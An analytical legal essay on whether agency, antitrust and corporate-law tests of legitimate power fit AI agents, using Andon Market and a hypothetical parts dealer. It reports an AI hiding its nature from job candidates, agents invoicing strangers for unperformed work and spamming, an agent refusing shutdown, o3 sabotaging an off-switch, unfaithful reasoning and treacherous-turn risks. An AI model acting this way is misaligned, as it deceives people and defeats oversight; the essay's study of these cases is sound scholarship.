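# How the Law Separates Legitimate from Illegitimate Power, and Whether Its Tests Fit AI Agents

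## Power, legal persons and AI agents

Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one prefers, even when others resist. Most legal systems let people acquire a good deal of it. A company may win nearly all the customers in its market, a rich person may buy a newspaper, and a candidate who wins an election may take control of a police force and a budget. Courts and regulators step in over narrower matters: how the holder gained the power, for whom they use it, whether outsiders can see who holds it, and whether anyone can take it back. Antitrust, corporate, campaign finance and constitutional law all contain tests of this kind.

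Legislators and judges wrote those tests for humans and the organisations they run. Companies have now begun to let software set prices, hire staff and spend money. It is an open question whether the tests still separate legitimate from illegitimate power when software makes the choices, and the answer differs between bodies of law.

### Economic and political power

The definition of power above goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts it to study how AI might put power in very few hands. The paper covers military power and power over what people believe, as well as economic and political power. The four bodies of law deal mainly with economic and political power.

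Economic power is power over prices, assets or organisations. A seller has power over prices, which lawyers call market power, when it can profitably keep them above the competitive level. Power over assets means deciding what happens to money, buildings or patents, and it does not require owning them. The managers of a pension fund, for example, direct billions that belong to other people. Power over organisations lies with whoever can appoint the managers, hire and dismiss the staff, or vote a large block of shares.

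Political power is power over elections, officials or public decisions. A minister who signs permits has it directly, and a donor whose calls the minister always returns has some of it indirectly. Money can buy political influence, which can bring in contracts, so a single company's growth may raise questions under several bodies of law.

Antitrust law, which the UK and the EU call competition law, protects the process of competition, and with it customers' and suppliers' ability to take their business elsewhere. Corporate law protects investors, and to a lesser extent creditors, from the people who manage the company's money. Campaign finance law protects officials' decisions from being bought and lets voters learn who is paying to persuade them. Constitutional law protects people from public power that nobody validly conferred or that nobody can check.

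### Lawful, legitimate and harmful power

Someone who objects to a company's or a politician's power may mean that it is unlawful, illegitimate or harmful. Power is lawful when its holder gained it and uses it without breaking a rule and, in the case of public office, when a rule also confers it. It is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept the holder's right to it. It is harmful when it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be. Weber called power legitimate when people believe it is rightful, but lawyers and philosophers more often mean that such a belief would be justified.

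Lawfulness, legitimacy and harm are separate questions. Old Sarum, an English constituency with almost no inhabitants, sent two members to Parliament until 1832, and whoever owned the land in effect chose them. That was lawful, but hardly anyone would now call it legitimate. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), agency staff had appointed a judge inside the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Constitution required the Commission itself to make the appointment. The US Supreme Court ordered a new hearing before a different official, and Lucia did not have to show that the first one had treated him badly. Power can also cause harm when nobody would criticise it on other grounds. For example, a shop with better goods and lower prices may put its neighbour out of business.

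Judges seldom rule on legitimacy by name, but legislatures have turned parts of the idea into rules. Some govern how a person gains power. Stuffing ballot boxes can void an election, and a firm that wins a monopoly by cutting rivals off from their customers may have broken antitrust law, while a firm that wins one with a better product has not. Other rules govern how the holder uses power. A company director may not secretly steer contracts to her brother's firm, even if the shareholders properly elected her. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from imposing unfair prices, but US antitrust law generally does not.

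Rules that cap power regardless of how it was gained are rarer. Under the Twenty-second Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody can be elected president more than twice, however fairly they won or well they governed. Caps matter for software that might gain power very quickly by fair means, because a regulator would have no grounds to object under rules that cover only how power is gained.

Stead and Hobbs also separate gaining power from using it, but their last step is entrenchment, the point at which nobody can effectively contest or reverse what the holder has done. They observe that heads of state have always needed generals and senior officials, and company leaders have needed boards and executives, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI systems that carry out orders could remove that need. Stead and Hobbs present this as a framework for research, not as evidence that it has happened.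 Legal caps on power also rely on leaders needing other people's cooperation, since a president who wanted to ignore a term limit would need a great many people to help.

### Agents, deployers, principals and persons

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, without a person approving each step. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which four UK regulators coordinate their work, distinguishes agents from assistants by whether they take action. In its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), a program that only looks things up is an assistant, while an agent plans and acts in a loop and may make payments or call on other programs along the way. An agent need not use a language model. The paper describes most agents then in use as closely supervised and limited to a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

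The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an AI agent to work, often a different company from the one that built the underlying model.

Lawyers and economists use the words "agent" and "principal" differently. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, and the agent's authorised acts bind the principal. A shop assistant who sells a lamp, for example, binds the owner of the shop. Economists use the words more loosely, for anyone who wants a task done and whoever does it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, use the economists' sense when they compare a designer's instructions to a contract. No contract covers every case, and neither does any specification of what an AI system should aim for, so they conclude that nobody can be sure what goal such a system is really pursuing. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in the legal sense, and attribution,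 the legal step of treating its acts as some person's acts, needs its own rules.

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. Humans and corporations both qualify, so a corporation can own land, sign contracts and defend lawsuits. A legal person does not need a mind. New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with two human guardians to act for it. Software is not a legal person in the United States, the UK or the EU, so if an AI agent operates a bank account, the money in it belongs to somebody else.

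### Andon Market

Andon Market is a San Francisco shop selling books, candles, prints and games, and an AI agent called Luna has run it since April 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety, took the premises on a three-year lease. It gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop there and run it at a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and chose the staff. It works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. It also deals with customers and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna interviewed job candidates by phone and chose not to tell some of them that it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt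 its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post.

Andon Market's homepage once described the shop as "AI-owned" and carried a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Neither claim can be true in law. Andon Labs committed to rent of $7,500 a month (Accounting Today, *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*), and it formally employs the workers on guaranteed pay. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, describes the company's AI-run businesses as having no human decision-makers. That description is hard to accept as stated, because people at Andon Labs still approve significant purchases, as Moneywise noted.

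A dismissal in August 2026 shows most clearly who decides what. One worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode from December, presents this as the first time an AI fired a human. Stan's report supports a narrower description, that the agent gave advice when prompted and the legal employer acted on it. Yet *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, had answered "technically yes" to the question of whether Luna could fire employees.

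Luna kept its name at Andon Market while the software behind it changed. In August it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by December the screen on the shop counter listed Claude Fable 5.2. When a company replaces its chief executive, it gets a different person, with a new contract and a reputation to protect.

The shop had lost around $13,000 in its early months, and in August it had still not made a profit. Agents do better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, the leading model finishes with about $15,500 on average. Andon Labs has since run a larger test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and compete to earn the most. Three leading models launched five businesses each on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 and a US bank account per business. *AI Agents Ran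 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Together, the businesses had made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, before computing costs.

The trial lasted only three days in the holiday season, so it reveals little about what agents could earn over a year. Their handling of sign-up forms is more relevant to a lawyer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would not agree to a website's terms of service for any business it was running, and it asked people for help 21 times. None of the three models is a person, but sign-up forms are designed for people, who have birth dates and can be bound by the terms they accept.

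### Who ends up with the power

Some AI agents enrich their deployers. A fund that runs a trading agent keeps the profits and any power that comes with them. The legal questions are close to familiar ones, though the software may hide whose interests it serves. DRCF warns that companies may tune agents towards their own objectives, influenced by partnerships that customers never hear about, and says that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. Andon Market belongs mostly in this group, since Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff.

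Other agents may manage a legal entity. The company owns the assets and is a party to the contracts, while the agent makes the choices that directors or managers would normally make. A human may still hold the formal office and sign whatever the agent proposes, although a draft bill in Delaware would let the agent be the legally recognised manager (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Either way, the company holds the power in law, the agent exercises it in practice, and the investors may know little about the company or the agent.

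The hardest case is an agent that no person effectively controls. Control is effective when somebody knows what the agent is doing and can stop it soon enough to matter. A deployer might keep every legal right over an agent and still lack effective control, for instance because the agent acts faster than anyone reads its records, or because everyone who had the passwords has left.

No agent described so far has gone that far, but some have done things nobody would have approved. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses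 from an online forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs, as the deployer, could still intervene, and it voided the invoices and disabled the accounts, but only after the messages had gone out. Total revenue was zero, so the harm was small, but billing people for work that was never done is an illegitimate way to seek money even if nobody pays.

An agent's refusal to shut down is weaker evidence of lost control than it sounds. Lichtenberg reported that Vendo, another of Andon Labs' agents, refused when a journalist at *Fortune* asked it to terminate itself and hand over to a human. But the journalist was a customer, and a deployer may well want its agent to ignore such a request from a customer. Hadfield and Koh cite a more worrying experiment, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to switch it off, though people could still end the run.

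### The parts dealer

The legal tests are easier to compare on a single set of facts. Suppose an AI agent manages a parts dealer, a company with $2 million of capital. The agent quotes prices, signs contracts in the company's name and spends its money without a person approving each step. Luna and the agents in Andon Labs' tests already set prices, deal with suppliers and spend money, but running this company is well beyond what they have achieved. The example has five stages.

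1. The agent answers customers' requests for a price faster than any competitor, and the dealer's share of its market reaches 70%. The agent then signs suppliers to exclusive contracts, under which they sell their parts to no other dealer.
2. The dealer's rivals adopt AI agents built on the same underlying model. Prices across the market rise together.
3. The agent creates 40 subsidiaries, which are separate companies under the dealer's ownership, and buys shares in a rival listed on the stock exchange.
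4. The agent spends $5 million of the company's money on an election.
5. A county government hires the dealer, and with it the agent, to run the county's purchasing. The agent now helps to decide which businesses receive public money.

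## Whose act and whose intent

The parts dealer's agent signs contracts, buys shares and spends money, but nobody can sue it, fine it or send it to prison. Before a court can judge these acts, it has to find a person who did them. Lawyers call this step attribution, and they have long practice at it because corporations can act only through people. A corporation acts when the right human acts for it, and courts usually treat what that human knew and intended as the corporation's own knowledge and intent. When an AI agent does the acting, there may be no such human. For example, a customer may want to hold the dealer to a price that was quoted by the agent and not by any employee.

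### Binding the deployer

Agency law has four main ways of holding one person responsible for another's act: actual authority, apparent authority, ratification and employer liability. American courts often take their version of these doctrines from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by the judges, practising lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. The *Restatement* defines an agent as a person, and a comment adds that a computer program cannot be one because it is an instrument of whoever uses it. Whether software without legal personality can legally be an agent is also an open question for British lawyers, according to *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Bristows. A court that wants to use these doctrines for an AI agent therefore has to apply them by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some than for others.

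An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. A buyer whose boss tells her to keep brake pads in stock has authority to order them. Software probably does not believe anything in the sense the rule needs, so a judge would have to look only at what the deployer did: the instructions it gave, the budget it set and the accounts it opened to the agent. Deployers of AI agents probably leave better records of these than most employers do. But for human agents, the word "reasonably" limits what an instruction authorizes. Read literally, Bottleneck Labs' instruction to make as much money as possible covers even the invoices for work never done. A human employee would have known that it did not cover them, so under the test of reasonable belief she would have had no actual authority to send them.

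For contracts, American legislatures have partly solved the problem. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed the terms. The dealer therefore cannot escape a supply contract just because nobody at the company looked at it. The Act is less helpful when the agent exceeds its instructions.

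Apparent authority fits AI agents better, because it depends on what the outsider believes and not on the agent's state of mind. A principal is responsible when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for it, and that belief traces back to the principal's own conduct. If the dealer puts the agent on its website and lets it send order confirmations from the company's address, customers may rely on those confirmations. A private rule that the agent may never spend more than $50,000 on one order would not defeat the claim of a supplier who had no way of knowing about it. The belief must still be reasonable. In December 2023 a man got a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for $1, but he would have struggled to persuade a judge that he thought the dealer had agreed.

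The best-known case about a chatbot's promises, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), had the opposite outcome. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, which nobody has since improved on, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation rather than agency law, and its decision binds no other court.

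A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by adopting it after learning of it, for instance by keeping the goods. The law then treats the principal as if it had authorised the act from the start. Bottleneck Labs did the opposite when it voided the invoices. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, which a principal may lack when an agent does thousands of things a day and nobody reads the log. Under the Restatement, ignorance of those facts protects a principal only if it didn't know it was ignorant. If the dealer's directors know they are not reading the log and keep the profits anyway, they may have ratified the acts it records.

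An employer is liable for wrongs, such as negligence and fraud, that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful and had forbidden the conduct. This is the natural model for AI agents, but two of its requirements do not carry over. First, the employee must have committed a wrong. Software owes nobody a duty, so a court would have to ask whether the same act would have been wrongful if a human had done it. Second, the act must fall within the job. Under the Restatement, it falls outside if the employee was pursuing an independent course that was not meant to serve the employer at all, as when a delivery driver takes the van to rob a bank. It is much harder to say when an AI agent is doing this. If the dealer's agent breaks into a rival's stock database to win more orders, it is plainly serving the dealer. If it does so because of some other goal it acquired in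 training, the dealer might argue that the agent was acting outside its job, as the driver was.

### What regulators have said

Regulators have mostly skipped these puzzles and focused on the deployer's responsibility. DRCF took the view that autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility in a March 2026 paper, which it said was for discussion and was not regulators' policy. The four regulators have since made the point more officially. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), their joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual consumers. On 16 November they wrote to ministers with their expectations of the firms that sell such agents, according to DRCF (2026).

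On the day Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, one of the four, the Competition and Markets Authority or CMA (2026), repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to AI agents as to any other product. Its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, states that a business is responsible for what an AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The comparison with employees settles much of what the common law leaves open, though only for consumer law.

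Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He held that businesses that use AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way for companies to avoid liability. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said this was not the time for new laws.

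These were a chairman's remarks at a conference and carry less force than a rule or a judgment. The comparison with a tool also works best when the agent did what somebody told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan notes that within days of the remarks, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly over agents that had operated outside the closed environments set up for them. In cases like those, the agent did something other than what it was told. The companies may well still be responsible, but for deploying something dangerous without enough control rather than for giving it a bad order.

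The regulators can be confident because the laws they were discussing rarely depend on anyone's state of mind. An advertisement can be deceptive under the FTC Act even if the advertiser believed it, so once the agent's statement counts as the company's, little remains to be proved. Many other laws also require proof of intent or knowledge.

### Why intent matters

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that hacking laws are badly equipped for AI agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Ohm agreed that an agent's acts are not independent of the people who made it, but said that a company could send out an agent without intending the break-in it commits.

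Attempted monopolisation raises the same difficulty for power over markets. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), a couple who distributed products made from sorbothane, a shock-absorbing polymer, had lost the business to a rival distributor and sued. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer both an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success from unfair conduct alone. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was wrong. A plaintiff must prove three things:

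1. The defendant engaged in exclusionary conduct.
2. It had a specific intent to monopolise.
3. It had a dangerous probability of gaining monopoly power, which a court can assess only after working out what the market is and how strong the defendant is in it.

"Specific intent" means an aim to control prices or destroy competition, and a wish to beat one's rivals does not count. The law requires it because an attempt to monopolize has not yet produced a monopoly whose effects a court could examine, and the early steps of a plan to shut rivals out can look just like ordinary hard selling. A manager's email about starving competitors of parts helps a court tell the two apart.

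Suppose that the parts dealer's agent signs up suppliers on exclusive terms and no human at the company has thought about the rivals. There may still be something like the email, since agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before acting. That reasoning would be valuable evidence, though not always reliable. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the answer options in example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then picked A more often and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. Even if the agent wrote down a frank plan to starve the competition, someone would still have to decide whether that plan counted as the dealer's, because the agent is not the defendant.

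In 1945 Judge Learned Hand, deciding the government's case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, wrote that "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing." But a company with an unsupervised AI agent might monopolize a market without knowing it.

### Three substitutes for a state of mind

If courts required a human who intended the result, companies could escape intent-based laws by delegating to software, as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They recommend objective standards, which either compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done or ascribe an intention without looking for a mental state.

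A court can look at what the deployer knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price when the exchange's systems failed. The other side argued that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. No human was involved at the moment of sale, so the judges examined what the programmer knew and had in mind when he wrote the program and in the period up to the trades. He had not set out to exploit anybody's error, and the sales stood. The court's reasoning depended on the program being deterministic, meaning that it did exactly what its author had specified in advance. Someone who writes a prompt like "run the shop at a profit" specifies very little, so he will often not have thought about the act in dispute at all.

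A recklessness test covers more deployers than an intent test does. A deployer is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and carries on without a good reason, for example after several warnings that its agent is inventing invoices. The test still blames only people who made a choice, and the doctrine of wilful blindness extends it to some of those who deliberately avoid finding out. But it favours deployers who never looked and had no particular reason to. Recklessness also falls short of the specific intent that *Spectrum Sports* requires, so using it there would mean changing the law.

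Strict liability does not depend on the defendant's mental state. A person who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. Applied to AI agents, the rule gives deployers a reason to supervise them and no advantage in not knowing what they do. It works well for harms that are easy to recognise, such as a false statement or a damaged car. Competition is harder, because a business legitimately harms its rivals every time it wins a customer from them. Without a test of intent, the definition of exclusionary conduct would have to be precise enough on its own to distinguish legitimate competition from illegitimate exclusion.

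The remaining option is to presume the mental state from the facts. The most developed version is in the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill on companies run by AI agents, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The draft of 2 June would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. Under § 81-103(e), courts would presume that the agent and the AIC both know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. Under § 81-103(f), they would presume that the agent intended every act it took or directed someone else to take, as well as the consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual could reasonably have foreseen.

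The presumption of knowledge is very broad. Suppose that the parts dealer is an AIC and its agent wrongly tells a garage that a brake disc fits a certain van. The manufacturer's catalogue was in the model's training data, but the agent never consulted it. A human salesman who could have worked out the truth but did not bother would be careless. The dealer, unless it could rebut the presumption, would be treated as having known that the statement was false, which is most of what fraud requires. The presumption covers more as models improve, because a better model can derive more. The drafters separately define a violation of law as "willful" if the violator knew or should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. A model trained on statutes and case reports can derive a great deal of law, so nearly all of an AIC's violations might count as willful.

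The draft presumes that an agent knows what it can work out, but presumes intent only for consequences that a prudent human could foresee. If the agent foresaw a market effect that no human would have spotted, a court would presume that it knew the facts but not that it intended the effect. The presumption of intent therefore leaves out the case in which an AI agent's foresight is most dangerous. The draft also mentions the AIC only in the subsection on knowledge. To treat the agent's presumed intent as the company's, a court would have to rely on general principles of law, which the draft preserves where they are consistent with it. That step is probably easy when the agent is the company's manager, but it is odd that a bill written for this purpose leaves it out.

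Treating foreseeable results as intended also weakens a distinction that courts have defended elsewhere. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. A year earlier, in *United States v. United States Gypsum*, it had refused to let juries in criminal antitrust cases presume intent from an effect on prices. The Delaware presumptions are safer in civil cases, where the stakes are lower and legislatures have more freedom to shift the burden of proof.

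They would not bind a federal court applying federal antitrust law. If Congress copied them, the intent requirement for attempted monopolisation would nearly disappear for AI agents, because any prudent person can foresee that exclusive contracts or a large price cut will hurt rivals. The plaintiff would still have to prove exclusionary conduct and a dangerous probability of success. That may be acceptable, but only those two elements would then protect honest competitors from liability.

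### Which AI did it

Delaware's presumptions assume that a court can identify one agent and ask what it could derive or foresee. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that this will always be possible. In their opening story, set in 2030, a user lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection, and the agent makes 17 copies of itself. The copies consult another company's model, a group of small open-source agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network had begun using a defense contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist. An agent with a plausible name and build number authorised the routing, but nobody claims that agent. The story might involve one AI actor or several dozen.

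Luna's change of models is a mild example of the problem. If the older model hired someone unlawfully, it is not obvious that the newer one did anything.

Arbel and colleagues split the problem into thin and thick identification. Thin identification ties each action by an AI to a human principal, much as "know your customer" rules oblige banks to tie each account to an identifiable person. Thick identification sorts the AIs themselves into separate, lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals. Courts need thin identification before they can hold a deployer liable for anything. Arbel and colleagues also want thick identification because they expect deployers to lose track of what long-running agents do, so that human liability will no longer be enough. They argue that the law should then penalize the AI itself. A competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid conduct that would make it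 lose the means to reach its goal, provided the penalty falls on the right agent.

Courts already have some experience with corporations whose knowledge is spread across many employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Courts have been more reluctant to find intent by combining employees' states of mind, as when one employee knew a statement was false and another innocently made it. A large group of AI copies would raise that problem constantly. For example, one copy might learn that every rival depends on a certain supplier, and another, told only to secure stock, might sign that supplier to an exclusive contract.

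### The algorithmic corporation

As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AIs run.

1. One or more identifiable humans own the A-corp. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.
2. The A-corp has a unique digital certificate. The law recognises a contract, a loan application or a transfer of assets as the A-corp's act only if it carries that certificate.
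3. The owners give the certificate to a high-level AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other AIs. One might be able to order stock and do nothing else.
4. A court can trace every certified act to the A-corp and from there to its owners, who may be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. That takes care of thin identification.
5. The A-corp holds the money and computing power that its AIs need. Its managers therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to audit the rest. A-corps that do this badly lose their assets and disappear. Over time, on this theory, each survivor behaves like a single agent with coherent goals, and a court can influence it by making it pay damages.

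The first four steps use company registers and digital signatures, which already exist. The arrangement would make it much easier to find out who is behind a contract, but it would help less with harms outside contracts. An agent needs a valid certificate to borrow money, but it can break into a computer or defame someone without one. The unclaimed agent in the home network story is the sort that would not have signed its work. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates, which would have to apply wherever an agent gets its computing power and its access to other systems.

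The fifth step is a prediction, and evidence from today's agents supports it modestly at best. Luna forgot its attendance policy, which does not suggest that it is ready to audit its subordinates. Better models may be able to do this. Selection also takes time and many failures, and the people a failing A-corp has harmed would be among its creditors. An agent that needs its resources for only one more transaction has little reason to protect them afterwards, and an agent with few assets has little to lose.

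Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their scheme treats software as a person. Their main argument survives this fairly well, since it depends only on agents responding to costs. Another objection is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to ignore the consequences. The A-corp offers little protection against this, because damages deter only a defendant whom a court can still make pay. They also consider the danger of an AI oligarchy, or of humans gradually losing influence as AIs do more of the work. This may be the most serious objection, because the scheme would make AI agents answerable by giving them control of property, and the more successful A-corps were, the more property AIs would control.

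### How far agency law goes

Other scholars prefer using the law of principals and agents to creating a new legal person, though they disagree about how much it can do. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds it a good guide to what goes wrong, since an agent knows things that its principal does not, has discretion, and may not be loyal. He is less hopeful about the traditional remedies, in which employers pay bonuses, monitor their staff, and dismiss or sue those who misbehave. An AI agent has no use for a bonus, and it may act too fast and too opaquely for anyone to monitor. Kolt concludes that governing such agents will take new technical and legal infrastructure, built around what he calls inclusivity, visibility and liability.

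Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, are less worried. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they point out that an agent can do very little alone. To book a flight or make a payment, it has to go through other companies' software, and those companies set conditions and can refuse. Desai and Riedl think this may discipline AI agents better than legal rules discipline human ones. They also want designers to use alignment techniques to help users prevent or correct mistakes. They oppose legal personhood for AI because they hold humans responsible for what their agents do, so they would presumably reject the A-corp.

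The case of Bottleneck Labs' invoicing agent partly supports each side. Its email providers cut it off, as Desai and Riedl would expect, but the human deployer had to deal with the invoices. The outside checks worked on conduct that the companies running them already recognised as abuse. They are much less likely to stop an agent whose every transaction looks normal. When the parts dealer's agent offers a supplier an exclusive contract at a good price, nothing in the offer would lead the supplier's software or the bank's to reject it. The dealer's rivals have a reason to object, but they are not consulted.

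## Monopoly: serving customers better or shutting out rivals

The parts dealer needs nobody's permission to sign exclusive contracts, but rivals who lose their suppliers can sue. In the United States they would rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, which forbids monopolising a market. Having a monopoly is not in itself an offence. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that the defendant has monopoly power, meaning a high degree of market power, and that it acquired or kept that power wilfully rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

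Grinnell's subsidiaries had 87% of the American market for alarms connected to a monitoring station. They gained that share largely by buying competitors, agreeing with others to divide up territory, and cutting prices where a competitor appeared, so the case was easy. The test from the case is the clearest line the law draws between fair and unfair gain. It is less useful for judging a company that built a better product and then also shut out its rivals.

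### From Alcoa to Microsoft

The idea is older than *Grinnell*. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Hand wrote that the law must not punish a company for winning after encouraging it to compete. He also wrote that a company might have a monopoly "thrust upon" it, for instance because everyone else had left the market. Yet he ruled against Alcoa, which made about 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Alcoa had kept adding capacity ahead of demand, so any newcomer faced a large, established producer. Well-run companies also expand ahead of demand, and few American judges would now condemn expansion alone.

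*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) shows how far the courts have moved. A New York law firm that bought its phone service from AT&T complained that Verizon, which owned the local network, was slow to fill orders from competitors that depended on that network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that a monopolist may usually choose whom to deal with and may charge monopoly prices. It said the chance to charge those prices, "at least for a short period", attracts talent and investment.

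Most disputes turn on conduct that might be either competition or exclusion. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington set out how to tell them apart:

1. The plaintiff shows that the conduct harmed the competitive process and thereby consumers. Harm to a competitor is not enough.
2. The company may answer with a genuine justification, such as a lower cost or a better product.
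3. The plaintiff must then rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Microsoft supplied about 95% of operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers. It gave internet providers a prominent place in Windows in return for promoting its browser and shipping very few copies of Netscape's. The court found that these deals closed off one of the cheapest ways to reach users. Microsoft's only explanation was that it wanted software developers to keep writing for its own platform, which in effect meant that it wanted to keep its power.

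The judges used evidence of intent only to understand the likely effects of the conduct. This makes monopolisation easier to apply to AI agents than attempted monopolisation, which requires specific intent. A court can read a contract and count the suppliers it covers without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

The plaintiff must still connect the conduct to the harm. Nachbar (2026), in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement*, points out that nobody has to measure competition in a whole market, only how the conduct changed it. The *Microsoft* court required only that the conduct could reasonably have contributed to keeping the monopoly, since nobody can know what would have happened without it.

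### Special responsibility in Europe

Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, but not to gain one. In *Michelin* (1983), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. Such a company may therefore have to avoid practices that smaller rivals are free to use. American courts also examine a monopolist's contracts more closely than other companies', but European law applies at lower market shares and restricts more conduct. The European Court presumes that a company with half the market is dominant unless the circumstances are exceptional.

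In 2024 the same court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for placing its own shopping service above competing services in search results. An American court that followed *Trinko* might well have let Google arrange its own page as it liked. The European Commission has since used interim measures to restore free access to WhatsApp for AI assistants that compete with Meta's, according to the French competition authority's press release *AI agents*. UK law has a prohibition much like Article 102.

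### Measuring market power

Lawyers usually begin by defining the market, and this step can decide the case. In 1956 du Pont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States. The Supreme Court put cellophane in the same market as waxed paper, foil and other flexible wrapping, where du Pont's share was below 20%, so du Pont won.

The modern method is to ask whether a single company that controlled every product in a proposed market could profitably raise the price slightly, usually by 5%. Suppose water pumps for vans sell for $100 and cost $70 each to supply. Raising the price to $105 increases the profit on each pump from $30 to $35. The increase is profitable if the company keeps more than 30/35, or about 86%, of its sales. If more than 14% of sales would go to reconditioned pumps instead, the market has to include those as well.

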